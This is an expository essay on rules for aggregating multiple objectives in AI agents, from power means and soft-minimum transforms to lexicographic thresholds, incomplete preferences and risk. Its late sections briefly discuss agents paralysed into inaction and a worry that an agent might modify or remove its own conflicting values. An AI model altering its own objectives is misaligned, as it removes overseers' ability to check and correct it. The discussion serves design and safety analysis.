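| p | A = (16, 1) | B = (9, 3) | C = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | **8.50** | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | **6.25** | 5.60 | 5.00 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 4.00 | **5.20** | 5.00 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 1.88 | 4.50 | **5.00** |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 1.00 | 3.00 | **5.00** |

C always scores 5 because its values are equal. The scores of A and B fall as p falls, and A's falls faster because its values are further apart. The agent picks A when p is above about 0.34, B when p is between about −0.26 and 0.34, and C when p is lower. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can sometimes lead to a very different policy, as happens on this menu when p is near 0.34.

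The parameter also determines the exchange rate between objectives. For very small changes, the number of units of objective 1 that make up for losing one unit of objective 2 is

(x₁/x₂)^(1−p)

At p = 1 the rate is always one for one. At p = 0 it is 1 at C, 3 at B and 16 at A, and at p = −1 it is 1 at C, 9 at B and 256 at A. At both of these lower values of p, the agent asks for more of objective 1 in return as objective 2 falls further behind.

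The case p = 0 is the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to bargaining problems maximises a product. Kim and colleagues cite work that uses Nash welfare to combine several reward models when training language models.

The Nash product (p = 0) also marks a boundary within the family. When p is 0 or more, a large enough gain on one objective can always make up for a loss on another, provided the other stays above zero. When p is negative, no gain is large enough to make up for some losses. At p = −1, for example, an agent with (5, 5) refuses any trade that leaves objective 2 at 2.5 or less, however high objective 1 rises. A designer who wants to protect the lowest value, but still wants large enough gains elsewhere to outweigh a loss to it, therefore has a reason to keep p at 0 or above.

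### The exponential soft minimum

Power means require positive numbers, so they can't score an option that makes an objective negative. The exponential soft minimum can:

−(1/β) · ln[(exp(−βx₁) + … + exp(−βxₙ))/n]

Here exp(−βx) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −βx. It grows quickly as x falls, so low values dominate the average inside the brackets. The logarithm then converts the result back to the original units. The positive number β controls how strongly the lowest value counts.

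| β | A = (16, 1) | B = (9, 3) | C = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **5.92** | 5.56 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 4.22 | **5.15** | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 3.69 | **5.00** |

The agent switches from A to B at β of about 0.12, and from B to C at about 0.24. When β is very small, the score is close to the average of the values minus β/2 times their variance, a measure of how spread out they are, so the agent behaves almost like one that adds, with a slight penalty for unevenness. When β is large, the score is close to the minimum. With two objectives, it can exceed the minimum by at most 0.69/β, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At β = 1, A scores 1.69, nearly the maximum possible for an option whose lowest value is 1.

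The exchange rate under this rule is exp(β(x₁ − x₂)), so it depends on the difference between the two values instead of their ratio. At β = 0.2, offsetting a small loss of objective 2 at B takes a gain in objective 1 about 3.3 times as large, and the rate is the same at (109, 103). Under the product, the rate is 3 at B but only about 1.06 at (109, 103). Choosing between the families therefore requires deciding whether differences or ratios on the scales are meaningful.

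### Transforms built for learning agents

Reinforcement-learning researchers have usually written soft maximin rules as transforms, in which the program applies a function f to each objective value and adds the results. Rolf proposed one called MORE (Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials). The 2021 workshop paper compares four others: exponential loss aversion (ELA), split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA), and squared error based alignment (SEBA).

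| Rule | f(x) |
|---|---|
| MORE | −exp(−x) |
| ELA | 1 − exp(−x) |
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) if x is above 0; otherwise 1 − exp(−x) |
| LELA | 1 + x − exp(−x) |
| SEBA | x for a performance objective; −x² for an alignment objective, which can't be above 0 |

A designer can first multiply x by a scaling factor, which Smith and colleagues left at 1 in their experiments. ELA is MORE with 1 added, so that a value of zero scores zero. ELA and MORE always give the same ranking of options that have the same number of objectives, and this ranking also matches that of the exponential soft minimum at β = 1. SFELLA equals ELA for losses but uses a logarithm for gains, so that large gains keep some weight. LELA's slope never falls below 1, so a further unit always adds at least one point.

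SEBA counts performance objectives, such as profit, linearly. Alignment objectives measure how far something has moved from its target, such as zero harm or the best temperature, and SEBA penalizes the square of that distance, as in the homeostasis argument.

The next table shows the scores for the menu, for an option that gains 30 on objective 1 and loses 3 on objective 2, and for doing nothing. SEBA has no scores for the menu because neither of the menu's objectives is a deviation from a target. In the last two columns, objective 1 is performance and objective 2 is alignment.

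| Rule | A = (16, 1) | B = (9, 3) | C = (5, 5) | (30, −3) | Nothing = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | **17** | 12 | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| MORE | −0.37 | −0.05 | **−0.01** | −20.09 | −2 |
| ELA | 1.63 | 1.95 | **1.99** | −18.09 | 0 |
| SFELLA | 3.53 | **3.69** | 3.58 | −15.65 | 0 |
| LELA | **18.63** | 13.95 | 11.99 | 8.91 | 0 |
| SEBA | – | – | – | 21 | 0 |

The agent picks C under MORE and ELA, B under SFELLA, and A under LELA. Under MORE, ELA and SFELLA, it would rather do nothing than gain 30 and lose 3, but under LELA and SEBA it accepts the trade.

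These rules differ most in how large a gain in one objective is needed to offset a loss in another. The table shows how much objective 1 must rise to make up for a fall in objective 2 when an agent starts at (0, 0).

| Rule | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SEBA | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| LELA | 1.9 | 7.4 | 21.1 |
| SFELLA | 4.6 | 594 | About 194 million |
| MORE and ELA | No gain is enough | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

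Under SFELLA, the gain needed to offset a loss rises this quickly because the function combines an exponential penalty with a logarithmic reward. A large enough gain can in principle offset any loss, but the agent treats losses above about 2 as almost prohibited. Under MORE and ELA, no gain on one objective can offset a loss of more than 0.69 on another. How strict these thresholds are depends heavily on the units, since a loss of 3 metres becomes a loss of 300 if the designer switches to centimetres.

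Several gains can together outweigh a loss that one gain can't. Suppose an action adds 5 units to each of ten objectives and takes 0.5 from an eleventh. An agent using maximin rejects it in favour of doing nothing, because −0.5 is below 0. SFELLA scores the gains at 17.9 and the loss at −0.6, so an agent using it goes ahead. If the loss were 3, the penalty would be 19.1 and the agent would decline. In the workshop paper, SFELLA was meant to avoid the paralysis of maximin without ignoring serious harm.

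A designer can also give some objectives priority. Al-Husaini and Rolf use a variant of MORE called C-MORE, which subtracts a constant from an objective value before transforming it. If the constant for objective 1 is 5, the agent treats 5 units of it as zero. The menu then becomes (11, 1), (4, 3) and (0, 5), and the agent picks B instead of C. Unlike a fixed weight in a linear sum, the constant gives objective 1 priority only until the agent has enough of it.

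### Weights that depend on rank

Another way to favour the worst-served objective is to use a weighted sum in which the weights depend on rank. The generalised Gini rule sorts an option's values from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest, a smaller one to the next, and so on. The economist John Weymark described it in 1981. The rule is close to the ordinary average when the weights are nearly equal, and close to maximin when almost all the weight is on the lowest value.

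The agent can calculate the same score by trying every way of assigning the weights to the objectives and keeping the lowest total. Siddique, Li and Cao give the example of values (3, 1) with weights 2 and 1. The two possible totals are 7 and 5, so the score is 5. For values (2, 3), the totals are 8 and 7, so the score is 7.

On the menu, objective 2 is never higher than objective 1, so it always takes the larger weight. If that weight is w and the other is 1 − w, the scores are

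A: 16 − 15w  B: 9 − 6w  C: 5

A wins when w is below 11/15 (about 0.73), C wins above that, and B never wins. At the switching point, A and C both score 5, while B scores 4.6. The rule is linear for any set of options whose objectives fall in the same order, so here it misses B for the same reason the linear sum does.

A linear sum and the rank-weighted rule can disagree when the order of the objectives changes. Suppose the menu also contains D = (1, 16), the mirror image of A, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A linear sum that gives objective 2 a weight of 0.8 picks D, with 13 points. The rank-weighted rule gives A and D 4 points each and picks C, with 5. Under the rank-weighted rule, an objective loses its extra weight once it is no longer behind.

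Siddique, Li and Cao trained reinforcement-learning agents to maximise this rule in three simulations. In one, the agent manages endangered sea otters and the abalone they eat, with each species' population density as an objective. In the other two, the agent collects resources or chooses advertisements for seven products. The agents got higher generalised Gini scores than the methods they were compared with, which is unsurprising because they were trained for that score. Their results were usually more even as well. In the resource task, however, the version that chose actions at random according to learned probabilities had less even results than the other two versions, because it collected more in total and did especially well on its best objective.

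The researchers also argue that some linear sum could have picked the winning policy. This is true on the menu, but in general it requires that the agent can mix policies, as the fungibility theorem does. Suppose the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With rank weights of 0.8 on the lower score and 0.2 on the higher, (4, 4) scores 4 and the others score 2 each. But no linear sum picks (4, 4), because one of the others always scores higher.

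Other recent work uses the rule without training an agent on it from the start. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) take an agent trained on a plain sum and leave it unchanged. A second network estimates how fair the result of each action would be, given what each objective has received so far, and the program uses that estimate to raise or lower the action's probability. They report much fairer results with little loss in the original task. *LEMUR* (2026) uses weights that halve at each rank to measure how well a simulated running robot serves two teachers with different preferences. On the menu, those weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, and A would win with 6 points against 5 for both B and C. A generalised Gini score therefore doesn't guarantee much protection for the lowest value.

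### The cost in total value

Critics of diminishing returns object that all these rules give up value. Picking B instead of A loses 5 of 17 units, and picking C loses 7. An agent that faces the same choice a hundred times and always picks C ends with 1,000 units instead of 1,700. If a unit of one objective is as good as a unit of the other, critics see no reason to accept this loss.

The loss can be far larger under transforms that level off. MORE ranks (5, 5) above (1,000,000, 4.3), because the drop from 5 to 4.3 in objective 2 lowers the total score slightly more than any increase in objective 1 can raise it. If objective 1 were lives saved and objective 2 a minor convenience, that ranking would be absurd.

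Supporters have a good answer for bounded objectives, where the total doesn't measure value. For someone who needs ten units of food, twenty are not twice as good. Pihlakas adds that even safety measures need diminishing returns. An agent that puts too much weight on proving itself safe might spend everything it has on further checks, and nobody would want to build it. Here, adding up untransformed values could waste more than a concave rule would.

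The answer is weaker for unbounded objectives. Unless the transform only corrects a poor measure of value, the agent gives up some good, and its designer has to defend that on grounds of fairness or caution. The designer can at least limit the loss by choosing a rule that doesn't level off. Under the product, SFELLA and LELA, for example, (1,000,000, 4.3) easily beats (5, 5). And since strictly increasing rules never pick a dominated option, the agent refuses a gain in the total only when it would lower some objective.

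Concave rules can also produce extreme behavior when an agent can't bring some objective up to an acceptable level. Suppose one objective is stuck near −10 under MORE. Raising it by 0.0001 adds about 2.2 points to the total, while raising another objective from zero to any height adds less than 1. The agent would neglect everything else for a barely noticeable improvement. Pihlakas calls such an objective a "negative utility monster", because it always remains the furthest from being satisfied, and concludes that an agent must sometimes abandon such an objective. The transforms don't determine when to do so, since each makes the worst-served objective more urgent the further it falls.

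## The case against a common currency: priorities, thresholds and incomplete rankings

With both linear sums and concave transforms, a small enough loss on one objective can always be offset by a gain on another. Some writers deny that this is true in every conflict between objectives. They either put the objectives in order of priority or leave some pairs of options unranked.

### Reasons to keep objectives apart

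Peter Vamplew, a computer scientist at Federation University in Australia, argues in a forum comment that a single reward is a poor basis for aligning a powerful AI system with people's interests. It is hard to write one number that accounts for every relevant factor, and a program may be unable to learn the best trade-off from that number. A program trained only on today's reward also learns nothing about other rewards, so it adapts slowly when people's values change.

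Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, add that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require it to consider several factors that may conflict when making decisions. They want an agent to have a main measure of task success and separate measures for safety and similar concerns. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same case and stresses how far a program's behaviour can stray when its designers get a single reward wrong.

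These are good reasons to record the objectives separately, but an agent can do that and still apply an exchange rate when it acts. Strict priority also requires that some objective matter more than any amount of another, and differences in units don't establish this. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers usually measure objectives in incomparable quantities such as money, time and carbon emissions. But commuters trade money for time whenever they pay for a faster train. Strict priority is more plausible when the objective is to avoid catastrophic harm.

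### Strict priority and thresholds

The simplest rule without an exchange rate is lexicographic ordering, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent compares options on the most important objective and looks at the next objective only if they tie. Suppose the menu is A = (16, 1), B = (9, 3) and C = (5, 5), where the first number is performance and the second is safety. If safety comes first, the agent picks C. It would still pick C if A offered a million units of performance, or if C's safety were only 3.001.

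Thresholded lexicographic ordering softens this by setting a level of safety that counts as enough. In Tercan and Prabhu's definition, the user puts the objectives in order and sets a threshold for each one except the last. With a safety threshold of 3, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It treats any safety value above 3 as 3, so the values 1, 3 and 5 become 1, 3 and 3.
2. It drops A, which has less safety than the others.
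3. It compares B and C on performance, because they now tie on safety, and picks B by 9 to 5.

The agent picks A if the threshold is at most 1, B if it is above 1 but at most 3, and C if it is higher. The rule can therefore select B, which no linear sum can do. If the threshold is 6, no option reaches it, so the agent picks C, the safest. An ordinary constraint requiring 6 units of safety would rule out every option.

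The rule behaves abruptly at the threshold. With the threshold at 3, the agent prefers (4, 3) to (1,000, 2.99), and it prefers (9, 3) to (8.99, 100). It also ties (9, 3) with (9, 5), so it can pick a dominated option, as plain maximin can. Using the original safety values as a final tie-break prevents this, but the rule is still abrupt at the threshold. Smith and colleagues think that in many circumstances an agent should learn to pursue both objectives together instead of securing one first.

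Some designers specify slack instead of a threshold. Slack is how far an objective may fall below its best achievable level. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a traveller, "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, while accepting a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest is slack. On the menu, the best option has 5 units of safety, so a slack of 2 accepts any option with at least 3, and the agent picks B. Adding the option (1, 6) raises the best safety level to 6 and the cut-off to 4, so the agent switches from B to C, even though it doesn't pick the new option. A threshold of 3 gives B on both menus, but the designer has to know in advance that 3 is a sensible level.

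### Why no single score represents strict priority

When safety and performance vary continuously, no function can give each option a real number that preserves the lexicographic ordering. Suppose one could. At each safety level, an option with one unit of performance would score higher than an option with none, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because the better option at a lower level must score below the worse option at a higher level. Every gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each safety level would have a different fraction. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist.

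A score exists when values come in steps. If safety scores are whole numbers and performance stays between 0 and 99, the agent can multiply safety by 100 and add performance. A then scores 116, B 309 and C 505, which is the order strict priority requires. This fails when safety values are continuous, since (16, 4.9) scores 506 and beats C despite being less safe.

Strict priority therefore conflicts with only one axiom of expected utility theory, continuity. This axiom requires that if an agent prefers p to q and q to r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent can drop continuity, keep the other axioms and still maximise expected utility (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*). Its utility is then a list of numbers, and it compares these lists lexicographically.

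Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. If an agent accepts this axiom for one kind of disaster and obeys the usual axioms otherwise, it first minimises the probability of disaster. It considers the expected utility of the safe outcomes only when two gambles have exactly the same probability of disaster.

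An agent that obeyed the axiom would reject a cure for every disease if the cure raised the chance of disaster from one in a billion to two in a billion. Real actions rarely carry exactly equal risks, so performance would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

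A designer could respond by tolerating small risks, for example any chance of disaster up to 1%. But this violates the independence axiom, which strict priority satisfies. Suppose option p has a 1.5% chance of disaster and performs very well, while option q is perfectly safe and performs modestly. The agent picks q. If a coin toss then decides whether the agent gets its choice or some fixed safe outcome, the risk from p falls to 0.75%, which is acceptable, so the agent picks p. Its preference has reversed, even though it gets the same safe outcome if it loses the toss, whichever option it chose.

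### Training agents on ordered objectives

Thresholds also make training harder. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning rely on the Bellman equation, which lets them ignore past rewards. But two agents in the same place with the same available actions should behave differently if only one has already reached its safety threshold. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the equation therefore fails for thresholded objectives. In small test worlds, thresholded agents sometimes stall.

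Strict priority avoids this problem. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a single non-random policy is best from every starting point with strict priorities, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If a designer instead maximises performance subject to a limit on expected risk, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, provide methods for training a program on objectives ranked in strict priority. In one method, the program estimates the value of each action for each objective. It keeps the actions whose estimated value for the first objective is within a small tolerance of the best, then applies the same test to the remaining actions on the second objective, and so on. Without the tolerance, tiny errors in the estimates would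 break almost every tie, and the later objectives would almost never affect the choice.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges on the right policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. Designers usually can't know that difference beforehand, but they don't need to know how much safety is achievable, as they would with a fixed constraint. The guarantee covers only the policy that training eventually produces, so the agent may act unsafely while it learns.

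Errors in the estimates are a practical concern for this whole family of rules. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested several rules based on lexicographic ordering, using agents that had to complete a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. They found that noisy estimates interact badly with nonlinear ways of choosing an action, a problem that earlier work had not reported.

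### Leaving some options unranked

Lexicographic rules still rank every pair of options. A more radical view rejects completeness, another axiom of expected utility theory, which requires such a ranking. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers commonly assume that a utility function models human preferences well and that a machine can optimise it. If people's preferences are incomplete, no single utility function can capture them.

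Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of expected utility for incomplete preferences. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, both as a description of people and as a standard for them. Under suitable conditions on the ranking, there is a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to one gamble than to another whenever the agent prefers it. A higher expected utility doesn't always imply a preference, because the function also gives different numbers to gambles that the agent leaves unranked. For example, the equal-weight sum agrees with Pareto dominance wherever one option dominates another, but it also puts A above B, which dominance doesn't. Aumann's correction (1964) added a condition to one of the theorems, which is met if a finite number of linear functions define the ranking.

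Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok show in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that, under standard axioms, a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking. The agent ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does. How incomplete the ranking is depends on which functions are in the set. Suppose a designer is sure only that a unit of safety is worth between 2.5 and 4 units of performance. C beats B at every rate in that range, so the agent can drop B. A beats C at a rate of 2.5, but C beats A at a rate of 4, so the agent leaves those two unranked. Narrowing the range to one rate gives a linear sum, while widening it to include every positive rate leaves only the comparisons that Pareto dominance already settles.

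Philosophers often defend incomplete rankings with the small-improvement argument. Suppose one treatment would give a patient 20 more years at 70% quality of life, another would give 15 more years at 90%, and the patient has no preference between them. If the treatments were exactly equal in value, adding a month to the first would make it better. Many people would still have no preference after the extra month. In that case, neither of the original treatments was better than the other, but they weren't equal either.

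Critics reply that the patient may simply be uncertain which treatment is better. On this view, a precise answer exists even though a month doesn't settle the matter. This weakens the argument as a claim about value, but it matters less to a designer. If nobody knows the exchange rate, an agent that acts on an exact one is relying on information its designer didn't have.

Gambles raise another difficulty. Suppose an agent compares expected values by Pareto dominance. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has expected values of (5, 5), so the agent prefers it to a sure (4, 4). Yet the agent prefers neither possible result of the toss to (4, 4), because neither dominates it. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) is about the principle that forbids this pattern of preferences, and how that principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete.

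### Money pumps

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent with them can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent holds B = (9, 3) and ranks options only by dominance. Someone offers C = (5, 5) for B, and the agent accepts because C isn't worse. The trader then offers (8, 3) for C, and the agent accepts for the same reason. It now has one unit less of objective 1 and the same amount of objective 2. A trader could repeat the cycle for as long as the agent had something to lose, which is why economists call this a money pump.

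Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the agent doesn't have to make these trades. An agent whose preferences run in a circle wants each trade, while an agent with a gap in its preferences merely has no objection. The second agent can make a habit of keeping what it has unless an offer is better. This protects it from the pump, but whether it chooses B or C then depends on which it happened to hold first.

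A less restrictive policy is to never accept an option that is worse than one the agent has already given up. The agent may then trade B for C, but it refuses (8, 3) because it once held (9, 3). Critics can object that its choices depend on its history, since an agent that started with C could accept the same offer. This is odd but does the agent no harm, because the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have kept.

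If the agent knows all the offers in advance, it can avoid the loss by comparing complete plans. Refusing every trade dominates the plan that ends with (8, 3). Agents that apply a nonlinear rule need the same kind of foresight to avoid waste. The money pump therefore shows that incomplete preferences require memory or planning, which is weaker than showing that they are irrational.

### How many options remain

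The larger cost of ranking by dominance alone is that it often leaves the agent with too many options. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options whose values on each objective are random and independent, with no ties. With two objectives, we can line the options up from best to worst on objective 1. The option in position k is Pareto-optimal only if it has the highest value on objective 2 among the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of Pareto-optimal options is therefore

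1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

With three objectives, the option in position k must be Pareto-optimal among the first k on the other two. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of those k options are, so the probability is that sum divided by k. Adding these probabilities for all 1,000 positions gives about 28.8. Repeating the step gives the expected number for any number of objectives:

| Objectives | Expected Pareto-optimal options out of 1,000 |
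|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

With ten objectives, dominance removes fewer than a quarter of the options. Fewer options would remain if those that do well on one objective tended to do well on the others, and more would remain if the objectives conflicted. With two perfectly opposed objectives, all 1,000 options would be Pareto-optimal.

### Decision paralysis

An agent still has to do something when many options remain. If it chooses at random, it may pick an option that is excellent on one trivial objective and terrible on the rest. A cautious designer might instead tell it to do nothing unless some action is at least as good as inaction on every objective and better on at least one. With enough objectives, that condition almost never holds. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of harming any given objective, independently of the others. About 60% of actions harm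 none of ten objectives, but only about 8% harm none of fifty. If the chance of harm is 50%, only one action in 1,024 harms none of ten.

Decision paralysis occurs when every useful action harms some objective, so the agent does nothing. Dominance leaves the useful actions and inaction unranked, so an agent with an incomplete ranking prefers inaction only because its designer made that the default. Strict priority can also cause paralysis if every useful action carries slightly more risk than doing nothing, as can a concave rule that penalises losses heavily enough.

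Smith and colleagues suggest that paralysis might be "a feature rather than a bug", because it can mark a good moment to ask a person. That seems right when the agent can safely wait. But an autonomous car that stops in the middle of a motorway takes a serious risk, even if its designers classed stopping as doing nothing.

### Keeping the vector visible

Even someone who rejects incomplete preferences can have practical reasons to keep the value vector. A total of 17 could come from (16, 1) or from (9, 8), and a supervisor who sees only the total can't tell whether the agent has neglected safety. With the vector, the supervisor can see the problem and change the trade-off, perhaps without retraining the agent from scratch. Some developers also prepare several policies, each for a different trade-off.

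The reader of the 2021 post who raised this point suggested that brains adjust trade-offs in a similar way. A plan that involves eating gains value when a person is hungry and loses value when the person is nauseous. The reader also wanted vectors with thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary, so that people could see in detail what a system was pursuing.

Smith and colleagues warn that giving an agent more objectives may not make it easier to predict, because the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially. They also worry that an agent with strongly conflicting values might have an incentive to modify or remove some of them. A visible vector of objectives is therefore most useful when it is short enough for a person to check and the agent can't alter it.

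### Two ordered sets

In the discussion under the post by Smith and colleagues, a co-author proposed combining strict priority with diminishing returns. To keep the strict order manageable, the designer sorts the objectives into just two sets, safety and performance. Within each set, the agent applies a concave transform to the values and adds them up. It then compares the safety totals first and the performance totals second. The co-author likened this to constraint programming, in which a solution must satisfy certain conditions before its quality counts, but noted that the hybrid still allows cautious trade-offs among the safety objectives.

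Suppose the safety set covers harm to people and harm to property, the performance set covers speed and cost, and higher numbers are better throughout. If the agent multiplies the values within each set, which ranks options as adding their logarithms would, three options might score as follows:

| Option | Safety values | Safety score | Performance values | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
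| P | (9, 1) | 9 | (10, 10) | 100 |
| Q | (4, 4) | 16 | (9, 2) | 18 |
| R | (2, 8) | 16 | (5, 4) | 20 |

Q and R tie on safety, so the agent compares their performance and picks R. If it had multiplied all four values, P would have won, with 900 against 288 for Q and 320 for R. The strict order between the sets prevents P's performance from making up for its poor protection of property.

The exact tie between Q and R is unrealistic. With continuous values, one option would nearly always be slightly safer, so performance would almost never affect the choice. The hybrid therefore needs a threshold or some slack on the safety score. A threshold of 12 still leads to R, but a threshold of 9 also admits P. The hybrid also needs exchange rates inside each set. R has the lowest score for harm to people and wins only because its high score for property compensates. A designer who finds this unacceptable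 has to put harm to people in its own set, or require a minimum level for it before the agent combines the safety values.

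## Where the rules part over chance and time

Among the options A = (16, 1), B = (9, 3) and C = (5, 5), B has the highest product. B is also the best choice under a rule that maximizes objective 1 while requiring at least 3 on objective 2. But if the agent may choose between A and C by tossing a coin, B looks wasteful, because a suitably weighted coin gives more of both objectives on average. Supporters of different rules disagree about whether a better average is worth having, and the disagreement is harder to settle when an agent makes many decisions in a row.

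### Options that no weights select

A linear sum never picks B, because the weights it would need contradict each other. Suppose objective 1 has weight w and objective 2 has weight 1 − w. The scores are then

A: 1 + 15w  B: 3 + 6w  C: 5

B scores at least as high as A only if w is at most 2/9 (about 0.22), and at least as high as C only if w is at least 1/3, so no value of w makes B score at least as high as both.

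Researchers call a Pareto-optimal option supported if some set of positive weights ranks it first, and unsupported if none does. A and C are supported, but B is not. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, call the inability to find unsupported options a fundamental disadvantage of linear sums. A designer who tries hundreds of weights on these options will find only A and C, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

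### A coin toss in place of B

Now suppose the agent uses a biased coin that picks A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise. The expected values are

objective 1: 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 5 = 9.4
objective 2: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4

Both averages are higher than B's 9 and 3. Any probability of A between 4/11 (about 0.36) and 1/2 would also beat B on both. Every unsupported option on a finite menu can be beaten this way, in line with the fungibility theorem.

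Each toss produces either (16, 1) or (5, 5), and (9.4, 3.4) is only the average. If the agent faces the menu ten times and the results add up, this hardly matters. It can pick A four times and C six times, which gives (94, 34) without any coin, while picking B every time gives (90, 30). But if the agent chooses only once and the coin lands on A, it gets 1 unit of objective 2, and having had a chance of 5 doesn't make up for that.

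### Averaging before or after scoring

An agent can apply its aggregation rule f to a gamble in two ways. It can average each objective over chance and then score the result, or it can score each possible outcome and then average the scores:

score of the average = f(E[x])
average of the scores = E[f(x)]

Here x is the value vector that the agent ends up with, and E stands for the average over chance. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the score of the average "scalarised expected returns", or SER, and the average of the scores "expected scalarised returns", or ESR. For a linear sum they are equal. For the geometric mean they lead to different choices:

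| Choice | Score of the average | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 5.20 | **5.20** |
| A with probability 0.4, otherwise C | **5.65** | 4.60 |

The coin's average score is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.60. An agent that scores each possible result and then averages the scores never needs a coin, because the average score of a toss can't exceed the score of its best possible result. An agent that averages the results on each objective first, and then scores those averages, may prefer a toss to every option on the menu. If it scores them with the geometric mean, the best probability of A is about 0.398, so 0.4 is almost ideal.

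Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give a similar example in which a program maximises the sum of the logarithms of its two totals, which ranks results in the same order as their product. Two of its three actions each give lopsided totals with a product of 9. The third is a compromise with a product of 16. If the program maximises its average score, it picks the compromise, which no linear weights select. If it maximises the score of its average totals, it tosses a fair coin between the lopsided actions, because the average totals then have a product of 25.

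The geometric mean and the product rank sure options identically, and they also agree about gambles if the agent averages the possible outcomes before scoring them. If it scores each outcome first and then averages the scores, the two rules can disagree. Given a choice between a sure (4, 4) and a fair toss between (1, 1) and (6, 6), the geometric mean favors the sure option, 4 to 3.5, while the product favors the toss, 18.5 to 16. A designer who averages scores has therefore chosen an attitude to risk as well as a way of balancing objectives, perhaps without noticing.

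The right method depends on who experiences the results. For a patient's treatment plan, Ding and colleagues suggest scoring each possible outcome and then averaging the scores, because the patient cares about their own cure and side effects, not how patients do on average. For someone choosing how to commute, they suggest averaging the outcomes first and then scoring the average, because a car that is usually quick can be the best choice despite a rare bad day.

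### Diamond's objection

Economists had this argument long before programmers did. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem. He argued that if two people want a prize that can't be divided, it is better to toss a coin for it than to give it to one of them outright, even though Harsanyi's sum is the same either way.

*Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) sets out the dispute with three lotteries for two people, Ann and Bob. The pairs below show what Ann and Bob get. The last two columns apply the minimum, as an example of a rule that favours the worst-off.

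| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Average sum | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always wins | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin picks one winner | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both win or both lose | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many people feel that each lottery is better than the one above it. The coin gives Bob a chance, and the last lottery also avoids leaving one person behind. The sum reflects neither improvement. Scoring the averages (what economists call the ex-ante approach) reflects only Bob's chance, while averaging the scores (the ex-post approach) reflects only the more equal result. Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues proposed a weighted sum of the two. With equal weights, the lotteries score 0, 0.25 and 0.5, which matches the intuition.

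John Broome proposed a different repair, counting fairness as part of what each person receives. If Bob is worse off for never having had a chance, losing after a fair toss is a better outcome for him than losing because nobody considered him. The planner can then keep adding utilities, but someone has to decide how much the fair chance is worth.

Fleurbaey defends the ex-post approach with the example of a machine that picks a winner and has the winner's name written on it. An impartial planner doesn't mind whether the name is Ann or Bob, so it shouldn't matter if the writing is illegible. Fleurbaey argues that a coin is much like the illegible machine, because one person is bound to win and the planner just doesn't know which. It is unfair if Ann always wins because she is the niece of the king's butler, but if an earlier coin toss picked her, a new toss seems to add nothing.

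The menu illustrates this argument. A planner who knew how the coin would land would be comparing B with either A or C. B's geometric mean is 5.20, compared with 4 for A and 5 for C, so a planner using that rule would pick B either way. It is therefore odd for a planner who doesn't know the result to prefer the toss.

Intuitions about these lotteries are also less stable than they appear in the table. If 0 means death, "both win or both lose" is an even chance of two deaths or none, and "Ann always wins" is one certain death. Ralph Keeney noted that when the expected number of deaths is the same, many people prefer to avoid the larger disaster, which reverses the order of those two lotteries.

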